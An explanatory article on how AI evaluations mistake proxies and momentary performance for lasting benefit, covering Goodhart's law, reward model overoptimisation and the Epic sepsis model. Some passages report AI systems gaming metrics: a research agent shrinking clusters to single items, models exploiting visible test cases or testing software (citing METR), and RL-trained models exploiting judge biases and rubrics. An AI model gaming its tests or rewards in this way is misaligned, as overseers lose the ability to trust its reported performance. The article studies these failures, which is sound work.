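# Proxy Displacement and Temporal Collapse: How AI Evaluations Lose Track of the Benefit They Were Meant to Measure

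## What the two failures are and where the names come from

Proxy displacement and temporal collapse are two ways in which an evaluation of an AI system can credit it with a benefit that people do not receive. In proxy displacement, evaluators substitute a convenient number, such as a test score or a user rating, for the benefit people wanted from the system, without evidence that the number tracks that benefit. In temporal collapse, they measure how people perform at one moment, often while the AI is still helping them, and treat the result as a lasting gain. Both terms, in this sense, date from May 2026, but the problems are much older, and psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s about what their tests measured.

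### From a metric to a benefit

A hospital buys prediction software because it wants fewer patients to die, and a school buys a tutoring program because it wants pupils to know more mathematics. Such changes in people's lives or work are the target benefit. They tend to be slow or expensive to observe, so evaluators record a proxy, which is something easier to measure, such as the share of correct predictions or the number of exercises pupils finish. Almost every evaluation uses proxies, and many are good ones. But the inference from the proxy to the benefit needs defending, and evaluators often make it without comment.

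Psychologists faced this problem early because they can't observe personality directly, only things like answers to a questionnaire. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. It describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that are used together as evidence about some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Any of these links can be weak. For example, suppose a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high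 score is a poor predictor of how well a model handles harder numbers.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) retells a medical case in which a high score did not mean what it seemed to. An image classifier predicted collapsed lungs from X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, because most of the positive training images contained one. It was therefore best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

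Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. The paper considers three claims that a high score might support. The claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry mostly holds. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, since GPQA covers three fields in one format. GPQA gives very little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability, though the model may still have it.

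Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, attribute much of the trouble to a skipped stage. They distinguish four levels of measurement: a loose background concept, an explicit version of that concept, an instrument such as a test, and the individual measurements it produces. In their view, machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. A school that made the concept explicit first would have to decide what it meant by learning, which could mean finishing tonight's exercises or solving similar ones alone next month. That choice determines much of what any later score can show.

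### Where the names come from

The names come from a May 2026 position paper about generative AI systems that do well on benchmarks but disappoint in use. The paper attributes this gap to three recurring failures: proxy displacement, temporal collapse and distributional concealment. Distributional concealment means that an average hides harm to a subgroup. In the paper's invented example of a coding assistant, senior developers gain 0.4 on a scale of usefulness while junior developers lose 0.3, and a single average would hide the loss.

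Temporal collapse has the same meaning throughout the paper. It occurs when evaluators mistake performance during deployment for durable capability and miss harms that take time to develop, such as fading skills or over-reliance, because nobody is measuring by the time those harms appear.

Proxy displacement has two meanings. In the main text, it means that an unvalidated metric has replaced the benefit, as when a coding benchmark counts programs that pass their tests but does not measure whether the code is secure. In the appendix's table of measurement protocols, it refers to a mistake about causes, in which evaluators credit the AI with gains that the human or the workflow produced. The remedy given there is to compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. "Misattributed gain" is a clearer name for the result of this second mistake.

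It makes some sense to group the two mistakes, since both give the AI credit that the evidence does not support. But they need different fixes, and neither fix works on the other mistake. A flawless experiment could show that a tutoring program caused pupils to complete more worksheets, but completed worksheets might have nothing to do with learning. An examination could measure learning perfectly, and scores on it would still rise over any school year in which teachers taught. Both mistakes can also happen without anyone trying to raise the number. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it, describes one way to end up with a bad proxy, but the X-ray classifier ended up with one by accident.

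Other writers divide the subject differently. Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, lists four kinds of invalidity: distributional, temporal, scope and process. The first two terms look familiar, but Henry uses them in a different sense. "Distributional" refers to test inputs that differ from what real users type, which is a separate problem from an average that hides a subgroup. An evaluation is temporally invalid if it tests a model at isolated checkpoints and so misses how the model changes during training; the term does not cover whether a human user keeps a skill. Scope invalidity means judging single answers when the system will carry out long chains of steps, and process invalidity means judging answers without the reasoning behind them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses "metric proxy collapse" to cover, among other things, targeted training that raises a benchmark score but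 makes the product worse for its users. "Collapse" there describes the proxy and has no connection to time. The vocabulary has not settled, so it is safer to rely on the underlying questions than on the labels.

### Three questions and one pupil

To show that an AI system has a lasting benefit, an evaluation must measure the right thing, show that the AI caused the change, and show that the change lasts. Doing one of these well does not help with the other two. Making a benchmark harder without changing anything else does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing, and it cannot reveal a trend if people or models take the test only once.

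Construct validity concerns whether the evaluation measures the right thing. The question about causes requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the AI. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a guide for officials who assess public policies, describes the counterfactual as an alternate reality and adds that a good one is open to all the same influences as the real case except the policy itself. Evaluators can't observe this alternate reality, so they find or create a comparison condition, a group or arrangement without the AI, to stand in for it. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central manual on evaluation, applies the word "counterfactual" to the observed results of that comparison group. This shorthand is harmless only as long as the group resembles the people who got the AI, because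 otherwise its results don't show what would have happened to those people without it.

An invented example shows how much these distinctions matter. A pupil scores 50 out of 100 on a mathematics test. The school then provides an AI tutor, and the pupil scores 80 with its help on an equally difficult test. A month later, the pupil takes another equally difficult test alone and scores 55. Comparable pupils, who also started at 50 and had the same lessons but no tutor, score 62 alone on that later date.

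| What the evaluator compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil with the tutor, and the pupil before | 80 − 50 | +30 |
| The pupil alone a month later, and the pupil before | 55 − 50 | +5 |
| The pupil alone a month later, and comparable pupils on the same date | 55 − 62 | −7 |

The arithmetic in the table is correct. A company that sold the tutor could truthfully advertise the assisted gain of +30, and a parent would naturally take it to mean that the child had learned a lot. That reading is temporal collapse, because the 80 measures how the pupil and the tutor did together on one afternoon.

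The before-and-after gain of +5 is a more careful figure because the evaluator took the tutor away and waited a month, so it measures what the pupil can do alone. But it also includes the effects of everything else that happened that month. The comparison pupils improved by 12 points without a tutor, presumably because teachers went on teaching. The tutor's own contribution was therefore 5 − 12 = −7 points. The pupil did learn, but less than they would have in an ordinary month of school.

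The UK government's guide gives designs without a comparison group its lowest level of confidence for this reason, especially when they rely on one measurement before the intervention and one after. It makes an exception when the intervention is the only plausible explanation for the change, which is rare and clearly not true of a classroom over a month.

The example leaves open several questions that real studies have to work to answer. The +30 does not measure the tutor's effect, even on the afternoon the pupil scored 80, because there is no score for the comparison pupils on that afternoon. If they had been averaging 56 by then, the assisted effect would have been +24. The fall from 80 to 55 combines the loss of the tutor's help with a month of forgetting. An unassisted test on the same afternoon as the assisted one would have separated the two. With only one pupil, the −7 could be the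 result of a bad night's sleep. Reading the −7 as the tutor's effect also requires that the comparison pupils really were comparable. If the school gave the tutor to children who were already slipping behind their classmates, some or all of the −7 would have appeared without the tutor.

The example also assumes that the test measures the right thing. If the school's real aim was to keep reluctant pupils from giving up mathematics, a tutor that lowered scores by 7 points but kept them in the class might have been a success.

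The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, already addresses all of these concerns. It distinguishes testing a system against technical benchmarks from evaluating its impact. It treats benchmark tests as crucial evidence that a system is effective and safe, but says that showing what the system did for a public service requires a distinct approach and broader sources. It tells evaluators to ask how far a finding will hold over time, since AI systems evolve and people change their behaviour around them. It also tells them to check whether effects differ between groups, which is the concern behind distributional concealment.

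### What the collected cases can show

The evidence in the May 2026 paper is a set of published cases, chosen because the systems had good scores and poor results. The count is 28 in the abstract, 24 in the caption of the table that lists the cases, and 25 elsewhere. The table has 28 rows: nine on education, six on software, nine on healthcare and four on law. The discrepancy looks like an editing slip and matters little, because the total carries no statistical weight. The cases can show that the failures happen in several fields and with several kinds of metric, but not how often, because there is no total number of systems to compare them with.

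The evidence behind the rows also varies in strength. One row concerns an automated essay grader that kept awarding marks to nonsensical computer-generated essays, which is a very direct failure of a proxy. Another is based on memory research, which finds that effortful recall makes knowledge stick. AI-written summaries plausibly weaken retention by removing that effort, but the studies were about human memory and did not test an AI system. A third row concerns tutoring software, where researchers have seldom measured whether gains carry over to new problems, so the missing results could as easily be good as bad.

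Finding out how common these failures are takes a different kind of search. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them by keyword and screening to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then examined those articles. They found that 53.4% offered evidence of the benchmark's construct validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Coding the articles took judgement, and agreement was moderate when two reviewers read the same one. The percentages also describe what the articles contained rather than how good the benchmarks were, since an article can offer weak evidence for a bad benchmark or none for a good one.

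Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications critical of benchmarks by following references outward from one 2021 article, and they say the collection is not exhaustive. The complaints they found include weak construct validity and reliance on one-time testing. Because they looked for criticism, their collection, like the 28 cases, shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

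Neither review counts failures among systems already in use, and such a count would probably be too low. *Evaluation Blindness* reports that evaluation failures after deployment make up 10% of a labelled set of incidents, and warns that this class is the most likely to be under-reported. A faulty measurement doesn't trigger an alarm, and users who complain about a product can seldom trace the problem to how it was tested.

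## How optimising a metric separates it from the benefit

A metric that tracks a benefit well when evaluators choose it can track it badly a year later, because people or systems have spent that year pushing the metric up. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point about social statistics since 1969. He warned that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He thought school tests, for example, could be valuable under ordinary teaching but lost their value once teachers aimed at the scores.

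The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The three statements differ in strength. Goodhart described a correlation that tends to weaken. Campbell added that the activity being measured also gets worse, so pupils may learn less. Strathern's version drops "tends to" and covers every measure, which is more than the evidence supports. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

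### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal and so keeps only options that score above a threshold on a proxy. They describe four ways this can go wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Every imperfect metric contains some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Something similar happens when a developer tests many versions of a model and picks the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that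 ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their measurement errors were normal and independent, the highest score would still exceed that variant's true quality by an average of about two standard deviations of the error.

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the benefit only over the ordinary range of values. Analysts may have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary data, or the process itself may change outside that range, as when a wind gauge under-reads above the speeds it was built for. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a deployed ranking system that optimised for clicks in order to show people useful content. Clicks rose, but session quality, retention and trust gradually fell as the mix shifted towards sensational and repetitive items. The team found that items with high click rates did not have high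 long-term value. Perhaps clicks were a fair guide to value except among the most clickable items. Pandey doesn't name the company or give figures, so this engineer's account is weaker evidence than a study.

The causal variant occurs when a metric and a goal are usually correlated, but changing the metric doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that did something similar. Its task was to improve a system that sorted items into nested clusters, and one of its metrics was coherence, meaning how similar the items in a cluster are. The agent found it could raise coherence by making more, smaller clusters. At the deepest levels, the clusters shrank to single items, which are perfectly coherent but useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added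 another metric, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once.

Adversarial failures need a second party with its own goals. In a traditional story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Pupils could similarly exploit the automated essay grader that gave marks to computer-generated nonsense if they learned what it rewards, although that case doesn't show any pupil doing so. The AI system can also be the second party. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, in which models exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task.

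Real cases don't always fit one variant. Pandey's ranking system also had a feedback loop, in which users reacted to what it showed them and engineers trained the next version on those reactions. This causal mechanism could have produced the same decline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that changes its users' preferences and found that optimising it could harm the goal, an effect that tests on a fixed dataset would have missed. An evaluator can't tell which variant is at work from a falling benefit alone, so Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four variants as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

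### How much of a high score is benefit

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that a score is the sum of a benefit and an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The best prediction of the benefit from the score is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of the benefit and the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the benefit, that covariance is just the variance of the benefit, and the variance of the score is the two variances added together. So:

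expected benefit at score x = x × var(benefit) / (var(benefit) + var(error))

If the benefit and the error have equal variance, an option that scores 3 has an expected benefit of 1.5, and the other half is error. If the error has four times the variance of the benefit, the expected benefit is only one fifth of the score, or 0.6.

The metric overstates the benefit, but higher scores still indicate higher expected benefit. An option that scores 6 has twice the expected benefit of one that scores 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call a version of this situation benign. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and benefit among the selected options falls towards zero, but their average benefit keeps growing. An evaluator who knows the two variances can also correct the overstatement by shrinking every score by the same fraction.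 However, estimating the variances normally requires measuring the benefit itself, at least for a sample.

All of this depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are extraordinarily rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare much more slowly. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If only the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high score is therefore almost always due to an extremely large error.

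If one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the scoring software and gets 100 points regardless of quality, someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will rarely encounter the fault. Among a million answers, about a hundred will trigger it and top the list, though they will be no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the benefit's, the expected benefit of the top scorers falls back to the average of all the options. With normally distributed error, a higher score always implies more expected benefit, but with such heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 can imply less benefit than a score of 3.

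Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising a model for drifting too far from its starting version. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed error can make this penalty ineffective. A model can gain a great deal of reward with very little drift by slightly increasing how often it produces the rare outputs that the metric greatly overrates. They then tested two public reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the tests and ambiguous in one. That is mildly reassuring, but their guarantee for light-tailed error also requires the error to be independent of the benefit, and they think it probably isn't.

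El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results show that how selective an evaluator can safely be depends heavily on the tails of the metric's error. If a metric has a correlation of 0.99 with its goal and the error is normal, their approximation lets an evaluator narrow the options to the top one in about fifty billion before the metric stops being informative among those left. For errors with thicker tails, their rule of thumb is to be no more selective than the top 14%. Under the same rule, a correlation of 0.9 puts the limit at 49%, and safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

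Optimising a metric can reduce the benefit further when the metric's error and the benefit are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to come with low benefits, and stricter selection drives the benefit to its minimum. In their example, the benefit falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how optimisation affects the benefit.

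### Over-optimising a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this subject. Companies that train chatbots often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then optimise the chatbot against the reward model. To find out how far this could go before it backfired, the researchers needed a huge number of true preference judgements. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They then used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

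They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the model itself to earn higher proxy scores. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the "gold" score from the large model rose, peaked and fell. If d is a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point, best-of-n followed the curve

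gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it held up to 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

Regressional error alone could not have produced the fall, because under the formula in the previous section the true reward always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers get very long. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. A penalty on drift did little except stop the optimisation earlier.

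These were GPT-3-era models, which the researchers considered too weak for adversarial strategies. The large reward model was also only a stand-in for human raters, so the experiment could not detect any gap between the answers people prefer and the answers that are good for them. That gap matters again with thumbs-up ratings. Still, the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

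Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra data helps in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeating the design with a 70-billion-parameter model in the gold role and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this formula is exact, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory implies that developers should let the amount of optimisation grow only with the logarithm of the data. They tested the theory by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed pool, without training a new model on the reward.

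Developers have also moved to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks an answer against. The same curve appears with rubrics, although they look harder to exploit than a single learned score. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score went on to reach 72%.

Part of the problem is that some judges credit answers for criteria they don't meet. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, reports that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge helps, but it can't check for qualities the rubric leaves out, such as relevance or concision. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained model beat its starting version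 on the rubric but lost to it when judges compared the answers as a whole. Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality on medical tasks from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale.

Sometimes optimising a metric reduces the benefit from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers became longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing, while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy was already dropping at the first checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a smaller set of 84 questions. The same effect can occur without retraining. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a score for well-explained answers from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new answers copied the expected vocabulary but were no more precise at identifying defects.

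### Failures that need no optimisation

A metric can also be a poor measure of the benefit before anyone tries to raise it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its developers had trained it to predict health-care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on them for the same level of illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

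Training an algorithm is a kind of optimisation, but it didn't cause this gap, because cost and need already differed in the hospitals' records. They differed for patients across the range of scores, so being less selective would not have fixed the problem, and neither would predicting cost more accurately. The developers needed to predict something closer to illness. Goodhart's law is a poor guide to such a case because it concerns what happens after people adopt a metric, and the mistake here came before that.

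Surrogation, a term coined by the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, is a failure of thinking in which managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal. A manager whose job is to satisfy customers, for instance, may start to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Unlike someone who games the survey, this manager no longer sees the difference between the two. Choi and colleagues found that bonuses made surrogation worse but that it persisted without them. A later study by Paul Black and colleagues found that managers surrogated after only being shown a measure, with no pay attached.

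Managers can surrogate on a valid measure, treating it as the goal itself. They may then optimise it without checking anything else, as happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many products it sold to each one. Sales became the aim, and staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Choi and colleagues found that paying managers on several measures weakened the effect of incentives on surrogation, presumably because it is harder to mistake several numbers for one goal.

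### Whether the law predicts anything

Goodhart's law doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular metric if it is taken to apply to every metric. It explains cases where clicks stop tracking satisfaction, but even if clicks track satisfaction for years, a defender of the law can always reply that nobody has optimised for clicks hard enough yet.

This objection succeeds against Strathern's wording. A metric that overstates every benefit by exactly 10 points is inaccurate, but it ranks the options perfectly, so selecting the highest score always selects the best option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves a more general guarantee. If a metric's error is never more than ε, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The best option scores at most ε below its true value, the winner scores at least as high, and the winner's true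 value is at most ε below its own score. The error bound has to hold for every option the optimiser can reach, including strange ones that nobody has tested, and a high correlation on ordinary cases doesn't ensure that.

More precise versions of the law do make predictions, and they sometimes predict success. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a model in which resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some of the things people value. Maximising the proxy eventually drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those things could have raised the proxy instead. Whether that is a disaster depends on where people started. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the world can have at most about 3.3 of each. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to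 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

Whether a proxy meets Neth's condition for harm can therefore be argued in advance. The proxy must omit something that people now have, and losing all of it must leave them worse off than they are today, whatever they gain in exchange. A department's publication count that ignores the significance of the work probably meets this condition. Harm also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will do great harm with a proxy that carries too little information about what people want, while a suitably limited agent can still improve on the status quo.

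The effect of a flaw also depends on whether the optimiser can find it. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in judge models. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

An evaluator can't use these results to predict when a metric already in use will fail. Neth's results concern the long run, with no estimate of how long that is. Applying the heavy-tail results requires knowledge of the error, and Majka and El-Mhamdi concede that in real settings people can observe neither the goal nor the error directly. Gao and colleagues could predict the later part of their curve because they had measured the gold score along the earlier part. For people without such measurements, Neth suggests optimising while things seem to be getting better, stopping when they get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This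 only requires knowing the direction of change, but even that can take time to detect. In Pandey's ranking system, different teams were responsible for clicks and for long-term outcomes such as retention, and it took several weeks to notice that the two had diverged.

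## Sepsis alerts that were credited with what doctors already suspected

The Epic Sepsis Model is a hospital warning system that can look accurate or worthless depending on when evaluators stop counting its predictions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover about half of American patients, released the model in 2018. It is meant to flag patients before they become septic. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it uses information from a patient's record, including any antibiotics, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

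The target benefit is earlier treatment and fewer deaths. An alert can contribute only if it leads staff to act sooner than they otherwise would have. The usual proxy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC does not take into account what staff already knew when the model produced the score.

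### The 2021 validation

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model developed this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it. Singh thought this definition was the wrong one for patients and hospitals, but he didn't think Epic had miscalculated.

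The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations, and about 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the missed patients still got timely antibiotics, meaning no later than three hours after onset. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 183 did not get timely antibiotics.

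These counts show that the model added little. It flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients whom doctors treated on time, but only about 21% of those they didn't. The alerts can't have caused the prompt treatment, because the study excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received them. The difference doesn't prove that the model relied on the doctors, since severe cases may be easier for both to spot.

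### Three cut-off times

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Hospital records don't show when a doctor first suspects something, so they treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate measurements as signs of suspicion. Lactate can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

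The researchers gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. Suppose a patient's score is 4 on arrival. Two hours later a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the score climbs to 13. After the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, the score reaches 45. The patient's highest score is 45 if evaluators include every prediction, 13 if they stop when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and 4 if they stop at the doctor's first order. Michigan's alert threshold was 6, so the model counts as having correctly flagged the patient unless evaluators stop at the first order.

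| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 has little practical meaning because it includes predictions made after patients already had sepsis. With the earliest cut-off, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so staff could have done as well by choosing patients at random. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) both say roughly that the model found 87% of cases, which is not what 0.87 means.

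An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. This may be partly because the evaluation used each patient's highest score. Sepsis patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, and a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score.

### How a doctor's order becomes a prediction

Kamran and colleagues attribute much of the apparent accuracy to label leakage, which means that clues to the outcome a model is supposed to predict have entered its inputs. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics. The orders go into the electronic record, which the model uses to calculate its score, and the score rises. When the patient later meets the criteria for sepsis, an evaluator credits the model with an early prediction that the doctor made, which is a misattributed gain. The X-ray classifier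 that had learned to spot chest drains benefited from the same kind of clue.

A prediction of this kind can be perfectly accurate and still have little value, because the alert is supposed to get treatment started and the doctor has already started it. Staff still have to read and dismiss the alert, and they may pay less attention to the next one.

How far the AUROC fell depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.61 for predictions made before doctors ordered fluids, but only 0.53 for those made before they ordered blood cultures. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so leakage would produce roughly this pattern.

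However, an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. Sepsis cases had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. They divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

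The simple model's fall of 0.09 is a rough estimate of how much accuracy any model would lose by predicting earlier with less data. The Epic model lost 0.15, so leakage would explain about 0.06, less than half of the fall, and the rest would reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early. The estimate is crude because the two models differ in other ways, and because nurses who are worried about a patient may check vital signs more often, so the simple model might have had some leakage too. Hospitals got no useful early warning whichever cause was larger, but the split matters to developers because removing the leaked information would make the evaluation more accurate without improving the early predictions.

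### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals in 95 healthcare organisations were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. The new version's inputs still include medications and procedures, so leakage remained possible.

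Wong, who had also led the 2021 validation, and new colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the sepsis patients whom the model flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new version often flags sepsis before doctors start testing for it or treating it.

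Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) repeated the check in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where the model ran without showing its scores to clinicians. Stopping at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made almost no difference. Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could be leakage, but a measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients in the comparison.

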